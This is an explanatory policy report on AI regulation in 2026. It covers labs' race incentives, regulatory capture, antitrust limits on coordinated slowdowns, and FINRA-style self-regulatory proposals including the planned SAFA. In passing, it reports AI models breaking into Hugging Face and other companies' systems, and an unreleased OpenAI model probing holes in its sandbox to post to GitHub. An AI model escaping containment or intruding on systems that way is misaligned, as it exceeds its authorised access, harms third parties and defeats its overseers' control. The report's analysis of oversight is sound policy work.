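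The labs' statements fit the game fairly well. In July 2026, senior employees of several labs signed a statement describing "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Amodei wrote in November that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

But labs sometimes slow down alone. Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks, and OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face. The game leaves out lawsuits, worried staff and damage to a lab's reputation, which make skipping less attractive than it appears in the table.

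### A third firm outside the rule

If there is also a third lab that the rule does not cover, perhaps because it is in another country, that lab skips the test. Its model reaches customers sooner, so it takes some profit, *d*, from each of the other labs that tests, but none from those that skip.

A covered lab that skips testing now gains 2 and also avoids losing *d*, so the penalty has to exceed 2 + *d*. A government can raise the penalty, but the labs may stop wanting the rule. When both test, each earns 8 − *d*, compared with 7 without a rule, so both would prefer no rule once *d* is greater than 1. The public also gets less protection, because an untested model takes a larger share of the market.

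The most serious objection to a purely American rule is that China might not adopt a similar one. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, has argued that an AI regulator would handicap the United States because China "will not adopt the same constraints". Kahn replies that China already has stricter laws than the United States on labelling AI-generated content. But those laws and China's registration rules for chatbots are not evidence that Chinese labs bear the cost of testing for cyberattack or biological weapons risks.

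Labs that want relief from the race can be expected to try to bring the third firm under the rule, and they have tried. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, OpenAI's Sam Altman proposes a US-led international forum that would certify countries and companies, using access to frontier models and markets as leverage. Amodei supports testing open-weight models as they get close to the frontier. Both proposals would reduce *d*, but they would also suit a company that only wanted to burden its competitors.

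### How a rule can pay by harming rivals

"Raising Rivals' Costs", a 1983 paper by the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman, showed how a firm can profit from a cost that it also has to bear. Suppose a new rule costs every firm 10 a year. A small rival that earns less than that leaves the market. The incumbent picks up the rival's customers, can charge more, and gains 15. After paying its own 10, it is ahead by 5, so it would want the rule even if the rule did nothing for safety.

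The result depends on the rival leaving or shrinking a good deal. If the rival earns 12, it can pay the 10 and stay, so the incumbent spends 10 and gains nothing. The incumbent also loses 10 if the rule exempts the rival. Support for a real exemption is therefore good evidence against this motive, but only toward the firms the exemption covers. A large lab might support exempting tiny startups while hoping to burden a mid-sized challenger.

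An incumbent profits more from a rule if it already does what the rule requires. If Anthropic runs a test voluntarily and the law then imposes it on everyone, Anthropic's extra cost is close to zero and it keeps nearly all of the 15. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, notes that Anthropic has already adopted some of the measures Amodei wants for the whole industry. A company trying to raise its rivals' costs would do this, but so would a company that believed in the measures.

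Salop and Scheffman drew on *United Mine Workers v. Pennington*, a 1965 US Supreme Court case in which a small mining company alleged that large operators had agreed with the union to impose high wages across the industry. The large mines used more machinery and fewer workers per ton of coal, so higher wages raised their costs less.

A rule can profit an incumbent and still be good for the public. If the rule in the example prevents harm worth 100, the public may be much better off even though the incumbent keeps its 5. To condemn the rule, a critic also has to show that it left the public worse off.

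### Regulatory capture and a test for it

When companies shape rules for their own benefit, people usually call it regulatory capture, though they use the term in several ways. The modern theory comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries typically acquire regulation and shape it to suit themselves. One of his examples was that American states tended to set tighter weight limits for trucks where trucks competed more directly with railways.

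Later writers widened the idea of capture. Ernesto Dal Bó's 2006 review, quoted in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), describes it broadly as the process by which "special interests affect state intervention in any of its forms". That definition is too broad for judging a particular case, since it would count a lab persuading NIST to correct a faulty test as capture.

In their 2013 book *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss narrowed the term "capture" to mean that an industry intentionally and consistently directs regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. This covers rules that are too weak as well as rules that keep competitors out. Carpenter calls the weakening of rules "corrosive capture". The book also distinguishes weak capture, where the public is still better off than with no regulation, from strong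 capture, where it would be better off with no regulation or a different regime.

Their work suggests a test with three parts:

1. **Intent.** The company tried to move the rule towards its own interest. Lobbying papers can show this, especially when a company says one thing in private and another in public.
2. **A changed rule.** The rule turned out differently because of what the company did. Successive drafts are the best evidence.
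3. **Public loss.** The change left the public worse off. The critic has to explain what the public interest was, in enough detail for others to dispute it.

All three parts are necessary. In its treatment of large-scale discrimination, the EU's code of practice meets the first part and probably the second, but the drafters' reason for the change leaves room to dispute whether the public lost anything. Because the White House's review framework is secret, outsiders cannot establish the second part.

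*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that capture need not involve corruption. *Law Proofing the Future* describes how it can happen innocently: officials know how little they understand, so they seek advice from companies that understand more and have a stake in the answer. AI has, about as much as any industry, the conditions under which that paper considers the danger greatest: fast-changing technology, companies that know far more than regulators, and a few firms that hold most of the resources.

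### What policy experts report

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of company influence on American AI policy. The researchers conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024, four of them in Europe, with experts from government, research organisations, advocacy groups and think tanks. They did not approach anyone working at a company that develops general-purpose models. Each interviewee saw a list of ways companies can influence policy and said which mattered most in AI.

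| Channel | What it means | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies steer which problems, measures and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Companies lobby officials and meet them privately | 13 |
| Academic capture | Companies fund or promote particular research and researchers | 10 |
| Information management | Companies choose what to disclose and what to withhold | 9 |
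| Status | Officials defer to executives' prestige or technical reputation | 7 |
| Media capture | Companies influence journalists and news outlets | 7 |

Agenda-setting is the most relevant of these to standards. A company can publish its own safety policy, promote it as good practice and leave officials to treat it as the starting point for a law. It can also choose what to measure. One interviewee complained that companies presented demographic diversity in generated text and images as the main goal of AI ethics, when it was a tiny part of the problem. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue over technical details because they know more about them, much as a military does when politicians question its strategy.

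Most of the experts feared weak regulation, or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to gain an advantage over competitors, and two of those doubted that it was happening. One said that developers were not trying to protect their products with regulation because the products were not yet a commercial success. That reason is weaker now, because Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached $65 billion by August 2026, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Kahn. The other said that barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars. That still makes sense for would-be frontier labs, because even an expensive test adds little to that cost, but it doesn't apply to a small firm that adapts someone else's model.

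One expert thought that some companies support regulation because they really care about public safety. The former staffer suggested that large companies support it because they want the law to require what they already do, so that their competitors have to spend money catching up.

Most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy, and Wei and colleagues warn against reading their results that way. The sample was small and not random. The counts show how many experts mentioned a channel, not how much it changed any rule, and the list may have prompted some answers. The study deliberately examined only harmful influence, so it cannot show how often company advice improved a policy. All the interviews took place two years before the industry changed its position.

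A newer study covers more cases but has a similar limitation. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of company influence in news articles published around large international AI events. They found 27 established patterns of corporate capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. News articles are useful evidence of what companies tried to do, but they can rarely show what a rule would have looked like without that influence.

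### The industry's change of position in 2026

The labs' requests for regulation in 2026 were partly a return to an older position. In May 2023, Altman asked the US Senate for a new agency to license the most capable models. But in 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta objected to SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor then vetoed. In May 2025, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

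In June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, and for AI that automates AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Altman and Google DeepMind's co-founder, Demis Hassabis, published their own proposals within about five weeks. All three wanted outside testing before release and a body that could limit access to dangerous models. They disagreed about who should have final authority. Amodei wanted a federal agency that had the power to block releases from the start, while Hassabis preferred an industry-funded body under federal supervision.

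The requests went further in the autumn. On 30 November, Amodei proposed a legislative plan that included a waiting period before a new model could help build the next one. The same day, Altman and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman argued for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence.

A desire for predictable treatment explains the timing of the June complaints well, since they followed the government's restrictions on particular models. It doesn't explain the autumn proposals, which go well beyond a clear timetable. Labs trying to escape a race would want shared limits, and an incumbent with a lead might want them too. By then the labs had also seen their own models break into other companies' systems, and this new evidence of danger probably mattered as well.

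Under the capture test, corrosive capture is plausible but not proven for the years when the industry opposed safety rules. Intent is easy to show. Constantin describes an industry that donated heavily to Trump's campaign on the promise that he would leave AI alone. The rules did change when Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. But he had promised to do that anyway, and SB 1047 had prominent critics outside the industry, so it is hard to say how much influence the companies had. Public loss is even harder to show, because nobody knows whether the abandoned rules would have prevented any of the incidents of 2026.

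Within the industry, the investors who paid for the campaign against regulation are not all the same people as the lab executives now asking for it. Anthropic's position changed less than most, since it had supported SB 53, the California law that followed the vetoed bill. By early December the requests had produced no new law, so there is no changed rule to test.

### David Sacks's charge against Anthropic

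Since 2025, Sacks has accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, and his accusations have become more specific. The latest concerns Amodei's November plan. VandeHei and Allen report that Sacks calls risk assessments and audits "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially when a lab sells a single family of models, but says they don't work for the many small custom models that businesses now use. In October he attacked a bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would treat any model trained with more than 10^25 operations as a frontier model, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). That threshold is a tenth of California's, and Sacks argued that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

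This is the Salop and Scheffman argument, and its arithmetic is sound, though limited. A fixed cost burdens a small firm more than a large one, and a fixed compute threshold covers more companies as computing gets cheaper.

Amodei answered the general charge on X in August, writing that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and help smaller competitors. He noted that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, that Anthropic objected to the lower threshold in SB 1047, and that the federal testing Anthropic supports would be stricter for frontier models than for others. A Lawfare commentary finds the same concern for smaller companies elsewhere in Amodei's writing.

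The reply is mostly convincing about small startups. Amodei overstates what SB 53 does, because developers below $500 million still have some reporting duties if they train a model with more than 10^26 operations. But a company that mainly wanted to drive out small rivals would not ask for a higher exemption. Sacks's point about custom models depends on whether the bill gives a business that adapts a large model the same duties as the company that trained it.

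The reply is weaker on open-weight models. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Amodei's proposals to brand-name drug companies designing an approval process that generic drug makers cannot afford. An open-weight model could fail a safety test however small its maker is, because users can remove its safeguards and nobody can recall it. Amodei wants rules that "leave room for open-weights models" while addressing their particular risks. But these models compete directly with Anthropic's products, and safety advocates worry about them for reasons unrelated to Anthropic's profits. A strict rule on them would serve both Anthropic's commercial interests and the advocates' aims, so Anthropic's support for one would not reveal its motive.

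On the three-part test, the evidence of intent is mixed, no rule has changed, and the public has not yet lost anything. Sacks may be right about a future law, but for now his charge of capture is a prediction. He is also a venture investor, and Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of capture charges that serve the accuser's own interests. His interest is a reason to check the argument carefully, but not to dismiss it. Concern about capture also exists on the left, where Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, supports regulation but does not want to leave its design to Anthropic and OpenAI.

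Sacks proposes product liability instead of an approval system, according to Constantin's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026). Under product liability, a company pays if its product causes harm. This is easier on small firms with harmless products, since they pay nothing unless something goes wrong. It works badly for very large harms, because a startup that causes a billion dollars of damage will go bankrupt before it can pay in full.

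### What antitrust law lets the labs agree

Labs that want relief from a race could agree to slow down without waiting for a government, but in the United States this is legally risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to release products more slowly closely resembles an agreement to limit output.

A safety purpose doesn't necessarily excuse an agreement among companies to limit competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had barred its members from competitive bidding on the ground that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that an association cannot defend a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful. The case for letting AI companies agree among themselves to slow down depends on nearly the same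 argument.

Standards are easier to defend because common test methods can help buyers compare products, but courts also look at how companies set those standards. Steel conduit makers once packed a standards association's meeting with their own recruits to vote down plastic electrical conduit. In *Allied Tube* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to give one of those makers antitrust immunity.

Companies have much more freedom when they ask the government to act. Under the *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine, competitors may jointly petition for a law even if they hope it will hurt their rivals. Labs can therefore lobby together for a compulsory slowdown, even though arranging one privately would risk breaking antitrust law. This means antitrust law does little to stop companies from raising rivals' costs through legislation.

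On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in northern California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. According to Huamani, they allege that the companies agreed, largely on 12 September, to slow development, when Amodei published an essay calling for cooperation and Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk publicly endorsed it within hours. The plaintiffs argue that a slower pace makes their subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to a lab slowing down on its own or to labs asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

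The plaintiffs need to show an agreement between the companies, and public support for a rival's essay may not amount to one, since courts generally require more than similar statements or behaviour. The plaintiffs also need to show harm, which is difficult when the companies have kept releasing better models. No court appears to have ruled on the allegations by early December 2026, so they remain untested.

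Even a weak antitrust case can make lawyers cautious, though. Amodei's September essay asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said the labs did not need to wait for an exemption or a law to begin. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, said at a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would exempt the most powerful companies in history from antitrust law, because they could use the exemption to collude and stifle competition.

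## The plan for an industry-funded AI regulator

Rival companies run much less antitrust risk when they agree on rules inside a body that a government agency supervises. American stockbrokers have had such a body since 1939. It has been called the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) since a merger in 2007. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed something similar for frontier AI, and the heads of several competing companies praised the idea within days. By late September, the government's version had stalled, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning their own body without government supervision.

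### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private, non-profit organisation that oversees more than 3,000 brokerage firms and over 600,000 of their staff. It is a self-regulatory organisation, which means that the firms it oversees pay for it and it writes and enforces rules under the supervision of a government agency, in this case the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

Nearly every firm that trades securities for the public must belong to FINRA. The law requires a broker to join a registered association, and in practice FINRA is the only one available. Members pay fees based on their revenue, staff numbers and trading. A firm that stops paying can lose its membership and therefore its right to do business.

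FINRA drafts its own rules, with advice from committees that include people from member firms. After its board approves a rule, FINRA files it with the SEC, which publishes it for comment and then approves or rejects it. Fee changes and some minor rules take effect as soon as FINRA files them, although the SEC can suspend them. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules.

FINRA examines every firm at least once every four years, and riskier firms more often. It cannot issue subpoenas, but it can bar people from working in the industry if they refuse to hand over records or testify. It can also fine, suspend or expel members. In 2021 the trading app Robinhood agreed to pay a $57 million fine, then FINRA's largest, plus about $12.6 million to customers, over system outages, misleading information and other failures. A firm that contests a charge gets a hearing, usually before a FINRA official and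 two people from the industry. It can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

FINRA's board must have more public governors than industry governors, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. People from outside the industry gained much of this power after the SEC censured FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), in 1996 for failing to police Nasdaq dealers who had been coordinating the prices they quoted to investors. To settle the case, the NASD agreed to give outsiders at least half the seats on its board.

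### The restrictions of June 2026

The labs became keener on a regulator with fixed procedures after the US government intervened against two of them in June 2026. The government placed Anthropic's best models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under export controls that blocked foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic then temporarily disabled both models, according to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal. It probably did so because a developer cannot easily check every user's nationality. The company spent the next two and a half weeks negotiating the models' release without established rules, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*.

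OpenAI wanted to avoid the same treatment, so it made significant changes to its new Sol model at the government's request. It also agreed to launch GPT-5.6, the generation that includes Sol, only to partners the government had vetted. The public release followed in early July, after testing with the Commerce Department. Both companies objected that the government's measures were excessive for the safety problems officials had found.

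Export controls are powerful but poorly suited to this job. They are meant to keep technology away from foreign adversaries, so they give developers no safety test to pass. The voluntary review that Trump had ordered on 2 June might have provided a procedure, but agencies were still designing it. Hassabis told Axios that the episode was "a bit of a wake-up call".

### What Hassabis proposed

Hassabis published his essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* on 14 July, after spending months briefing the administration and other lab leaders. It proposes a US standards body modelled on FINRA, under federal oversight. Industry would provide most of the money, because skilled testers and large amounts of computing are expensive. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. The essay gives no proportions, but Hassabis told Axios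 that independent members should be in the majority.

The body would choose a set of benchmarks and update them regularly. Any model that scored above the body's thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", whether American or foreign, open or closed. Models below the thresholds would be exempt, and Hassabis expects this exemption to cover startups and universities.

At first, labs would voluntarily share each frontier model with the body for up to 30 days before release. Once the body had shown that its tests were "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the labs.

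The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats and signs that a model deceives its users or tries to get around its safeguards. Labs would help write the early tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, so that developers could not train a model to pass them.

This definition of a frontier model has an advantage over a compute threshold. It is based on what a model can do, so it would cover a small company that trained a dangerous model with little compute. But the body would have to test a model to find out whether the definition covered it, and a developer that wanted to avoid review could try to keep its scores just below the cutoff.

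A larger gap is that the review happens only in the last month before release. Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (2026), a newsletter that assesses the Hassabis plan, also reports that an unreleased OpenAI model spent an hour finding holes in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, so that it could post a result on GitHub. OpenAI paused its internal use of the model. The planned review would have come too late to prevent the incident.

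Hassabis leaves the slowdown even less defined. He doesn't specify what evidence would justify one, who would order it, or what would happen to a lab that refused.

### Who supported it

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the plan, as did Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business and co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis. Sam Altman of OpenAI called it "thoughtful", and Elon Musk called it "a good starting point for discussions". David Sacks thought it had merit and preferred it to direct government regulation.

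Some of this support committed people to little, since the plan left the most contentious choices open. Sacks was a particularly uncertain ally. That same week he suggested that a strong new Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, was the result of America "tying itself in knots" over things like government approval of AI models. The second stage of the Hassabis plan would require something close to such approval.

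The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who runs the AI safety non-profit LawZero, understood the practical case for starting with a voluntary scheme. But he wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory one, and independent audits to check whether companies met the standards. Hassabis sets no date for making the scheme mandatory and does not say who would decide that the tests were ready. Amodei still preferred a government agency similar to the Federal Aviation Administration.

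### The Treasury plan and the film-ratings alternative

Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a government plan for a similar regulator. The regulator would be independent and report to the SEC. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing the plan, but Trump had not yet seen it. According to Claims Journal, the plan was meant to satisfy both Wall Street firms worried about AI-enabled cyberattacks and labs frustrated by inconsistent treatment. The plan would give both industries a larger role in setting the standards. Officials had not decided what tests the regulator would run, who would pay for it or what exactly the SEC would do.

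The SEC is one of at least three federal agencies with explicit legal power to delegate work to self-regulatory organisations and supervise them, though Kahn writes that it is the only one. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission oversees such a body for futures dealers, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission oversees one for the power grid. Congress gave each agency this power for a particular industry, and the SEC's covers securities markets. If OpenAI and Anthropic sell shares to the public, the SEC will police what they tell investors, but it will not gain the power to decide which models they can release.

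By September the White House was also considering a voluntary system based on film ratings, according to *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026). In the US film industry, a board of parents working for the studios' trade association rates films by the ages they are suitable for. No law requires a film to have a rating, but the big studios have agreed to have their films rated and most cinemas enforce the age limits.

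Film ratings work because the people who read them, mainly parents, are protecting their own families. But with dangerous AI, the victim of a cyberattack is usually not the customer who chose the model. An attacker might even prefer a model with a bad safety rating. Ratings could still help a bank choose a secure product, but they would do little to reduce the dangers that prompted the debate.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called Trump in the week of 17 August to raise concerns about a national AI regulator, according to a Politico report relayed by Constantin. The administration had meanwhile drafted an executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation for companies with state-of-the-art models, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. It had not issued the order by late September.

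Reports give two overlapping explanations. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft did not win enough support inside the administration. 李's Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, blames public opposition from Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

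Constantin sees a pattern in which the administration proposes a binding review, hears from industry and ends up with a voluntary one. The timing of Zuckerberg's call fits that pattern, but it doesn't show that he changed Trump's mind, especially since Sacks and others close to the president already disliked government approval of models. Industry was also divided, as some of the largest AI companies wanted a federally supervised regulator and Meta and Nvidia did not.

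Even a signed order would probably have produced only a voluntary body. A president can tell federal agencies to cooperate with a private organisation and favour its members in government purchasing. But without a law from Congress, he cannot make every developer join or give the organisation the power to fine them.

### The labs' own standards body

The labs' fallback was a joint standards body. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies were discussing it even before Amodei called for cooperation on 12 September. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September and traced the idea to Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

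Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to go ahead without government oversight. They tentatively named the group the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. SAFA would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents. It would also certify outside auditors and work out what the labs' earlier voluntary promises require in practice.

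According to 李, the working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. CAISI, the government's testing office, already does some of this work, but some members of the group doubted that it had enough resources. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, amid a struggle inside the administration over who should lead on AI policy.

The group had also not decided who would have to take part. It did not expect to include Meta or most open-source developers in the first round of evaluations, though a developer could be brought in later if one of its models reached SAFA's thresholds. Some people in the industry feared that the plan would let three companies write entry requirements for competitors who had no say in them. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He did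 not dispute that AI needs guardrails, but asked who writes them and whose interests they protect.

SAFA does not appear to have launched by early December 2026. The most detailed public accounts of its plans date from late September, just before the White House and several companies agreed to a separate set of voluntary commitments. Nobody has announced what SAFA could do to a member that broke its rules. The table compares SAFA with FINRA and the other proposals.

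| | FINRA | Hassabis proposal | Treasury plan | Film-style ratings | SAFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Nearly all brokers, by law | Frontier labs, voluntarily at first | Not settled | Companies that choose to | Not settled |
| Who pays | Member firms | Mostly industry | The firms it would oversee, according to September reports | Not settled | Not announced |
| Government supervisor | SEC | A federal agency, not named | SEC | None | None |
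| Sanction | Fines, suspension, expulsion | No US release, once compulsory | Not settled | A poor rating | Not announced |
| Status in December 2026 | Operating | Not adopted | Draft order stalled | No scheme announced | Planned |

### What gives FINRA its force

FINRA's strongest sanction is expulsion, because a broker cannot legally work without belonging to it. An AI developer needs no comparable licence to sell a model in the United States, so OpenAI could leave SAFA and keep selling ChatGPT. The second stage of the Hassabis plan would change this by making the test a condition of release. Even then, the sanction would work less well on open-weight models than on models that run on the developer's own servers, because a developer cannot withdraw weights that others have already downloaded.

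Stockbrokers' self-regulation also began as a voluntary scheme. No broker had to join the NASD when it started in 1939, but staying out was expensive because Congress had let members refuse outsiders the discounts that dealers gave one another. Membership became compulsory only in 1983.

The power grid took a similar path. American utilities had followed voluntary reliability standards since 1968 when a blackout in 2003 cut off power to about 50 million people. Congress passed a law in 2005, and the standards became binding in 2007. Neither case gives much reason to expect that "formalisation could quickly follow", as Hassabis hopes, unless Congress acts first or there is a disaster.

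A government supervisor also gives the body some protection from antitrust law. In 1963 the Supreme Court held that the New York Stock Exchange could be liable for making its members cut their direct telephone lines to two Texas dealers without giving the dealers a reason or a hearing. But in *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Court let exchanges fix brokers' commissions because the SEC had the power to review the rates. SAFA would have no such supervisor if it denied certification to a competitor or organised a slowdown. The protection also worries people, because it can shield arrangements like the fixed commissions, which investors had been paying.

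Government supervision also limits what a private regulator can do to its members. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA could not expel a brokerage, Alpine Securities, through a fast-track procedure before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. An AI regulator with the power to keep a model off the market would probably face a similar challenge. Government review would have to be quick to keep up with new models.

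Compliance is also easier for FINRA to measure than it would be for an AI regulator. Some of FINRA's rules require judgement, such as whether an investment suited a customer, but many are simple to check, like the minimum capital a broker must hold. The Council on Foreign Relations piece, whose authors include former AI officials from the National Security Agency and NIST, says there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". Models become too capable for the benchmarks, test reports often leave out the margin of error, and a certificate can be out of date as soon as the developer changes the model. Hassabis would address the first problem by replacing tests, perhaps every three months, but that would not show whether a good score means a model is safe in real use.

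FINRA's record is mixed, and Kahn collects the main complaints. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring brokers over investors. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that some large firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises on securities lawsuits, looked at FINRA's first year with the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted". It identified at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label, but FINRA had applied it to none of them. SLCG has some reason to find fault with brokers because it works on investor lawsuits, but Bennett's complaint is harder to dismiss because he ran FINRA's enforcement department.

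Low fines would be an even bigger problem in AI. Anthropic's annualised revenue of $65 billion in August comes to about $178 million a day, so Robinhood's $57 million fine would equal roughly eight hours of that revenue. Fines on a frontier lab would have to be far larger than the fines FINRA usually imposes, or the regulator would have to rely on delaying releases.

### Who pays and who sits on the board

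The Council on Foreign Relations authors do not object to a FINRA-style body as such. They call it a reasonable answer to a real coordination problem, and they treat their five open questions as requirements for its design and not as reasons to delay:

- **Independence:** how to keep companies that fund the body from controlling it.
- **National security:** how a private body should handle findings that would be useful to an enemy.
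- **Legitimacy:** why foreign governments and the public should trust it.
- **Access and talent:** whether it can insist on seeing models, and who will test them.
- **Measurement:** how to test models in a scientifically valid way and act on the results.

Their worry about independence comes from credit ratings. A company that sells bonds pays a rating agency to judge how likely it is to repay them, and before 2008 sellers of mortgage securities could take their business to whichever agency gave the highest ratings. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006, according to the official US inquiry into the financial crisis.

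This comparison applies better to some versions of the AI plan than to others. If one body tests every frontier model, a lab cannot shop around for an easier test. If the body only certifies auditors and each lab hires its own, as SAFA might do, auditors again have an incentive to be lenient, because one that fails a client's model may lose the client.

A single regulator has a different weakness if only a few companies pay for it. FINRA spreads its costs over thousands of firms. If three labs funded SAFA equally and one withdrew, SAFA would lose a third of its budget. A compulsory fee with a fixed formula would solve this but would require a law.

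A Council on Foreign Relations proposal would separate three jobs that the Hassabis plan combines. One organisation would write the specifications, which define "safe" and "tested", without money from AI companies. Industry money would fund shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an AI engineering body. Evaluations would be separate from both. Funding the specifications without AI companies' money looks affordable, because writing them costs much less than the computing needed to test a frontier model. The specification writers would still depend on the labs for technical information, but a lab couldn't cut off their salaries.

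The paper also warns of "composition drift", in which public members of the board acquire conflicts of interest and the board gradually loses sight of the public interest. In AI it would be hard to find qualified people without such ties. Paul Christiano, a respected safety researcher, was reportedly under discussion as a scientific adviser to SAFA, but 李 reports that he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and also advises CAISI. The labs have reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan about becoming chief executive. He was a White House AI adviser until June 2026 and before that a partner at the venture firm a16z, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). The working group may never have contacted some of the others on its list. A rule that most board members must be "independent" would have little effect until someone decided which of these connections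 made a person ineligible to count as independent.

An industry-funded AI regulator would face national security risks that FINRA has never had. Its early access to every lab's models would make it an obvious target for spies, and its test results could include working attacks, so it would need secure facilities and staff with security clearances. If intelligence agencies controlled too much of the work, outsiders could not judge the standards, as has already happened with the White House's secret review framework.

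The authors expect allies in Europe and Asia to hesitate before accepting an American body funded by industry. Kahn points to a more hopeful precedent in medicines, where regulators in many countries rely heavily on decisions by the US Food and Drug Administration. But the FDA is a government agency with decades of experience, while SAFA would be new and outside government. Kahn also notes that a test for models sold in the United States would not cover a model that another country built for its own military.

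### The case for a public regulator

Graham Steele accepts that a self-regulatory organisation could have a narrow role in AI. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…* (2026), written for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, he argues that it cannot replace public oversight. He worries that policymakers will lock in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. His colleague Elizabeth Wilkins is more critical in *Fear Itself* (2026). In her view, companies are using public alarm about AI to seek more room to regulate themselves, and she wants workers and civil society to take part in oversight. Wheeler, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, also worries that labs left to themselves will not put the public interest first.

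Supporters of self-regulation reply that a private body can pay for scarce experts and update its tests quickly. A City Journal essay written before the Hassabis plan appeared calls self-regulation the best prospect for sensible rules and describes the main obstacle as getting fierce competitors to collaborate. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since overcome that obstacle, at least in their planning, and Gomez calls their collaboration a cartel.

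The July proposal included federal oversight, so Steele and Hassabis disagree less than it may seem. Steele's criticism applies much more strongly to SAFA, which still cites FINRA as a model but has dropped the government oversight that FINRA has. This arrangement was not the labs' first choice, and a private body may still be better than nothing while federal action is stalled. But an organisation set up by the labs alone could make it easier for Congress to put off passing a law.

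Kahn makes the most practical argument for the FINRA model: it may be the closest thing to regulation that the Trump administration will accept. That argument is persuasive for a voluntary body but much weaker for a compulsory one, because Congress would have to pass a law to create that too. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, want Congress to pass a law creating a new expert agency. They use "regulatory debt" for the problems that build up when governments stretch old laws to cover new technologies. Putting the SEC in charge of AI safety would be an example. A self-regulatory organisation under a new AI agency would avoid that problem and still let industry pay for most of the testing.

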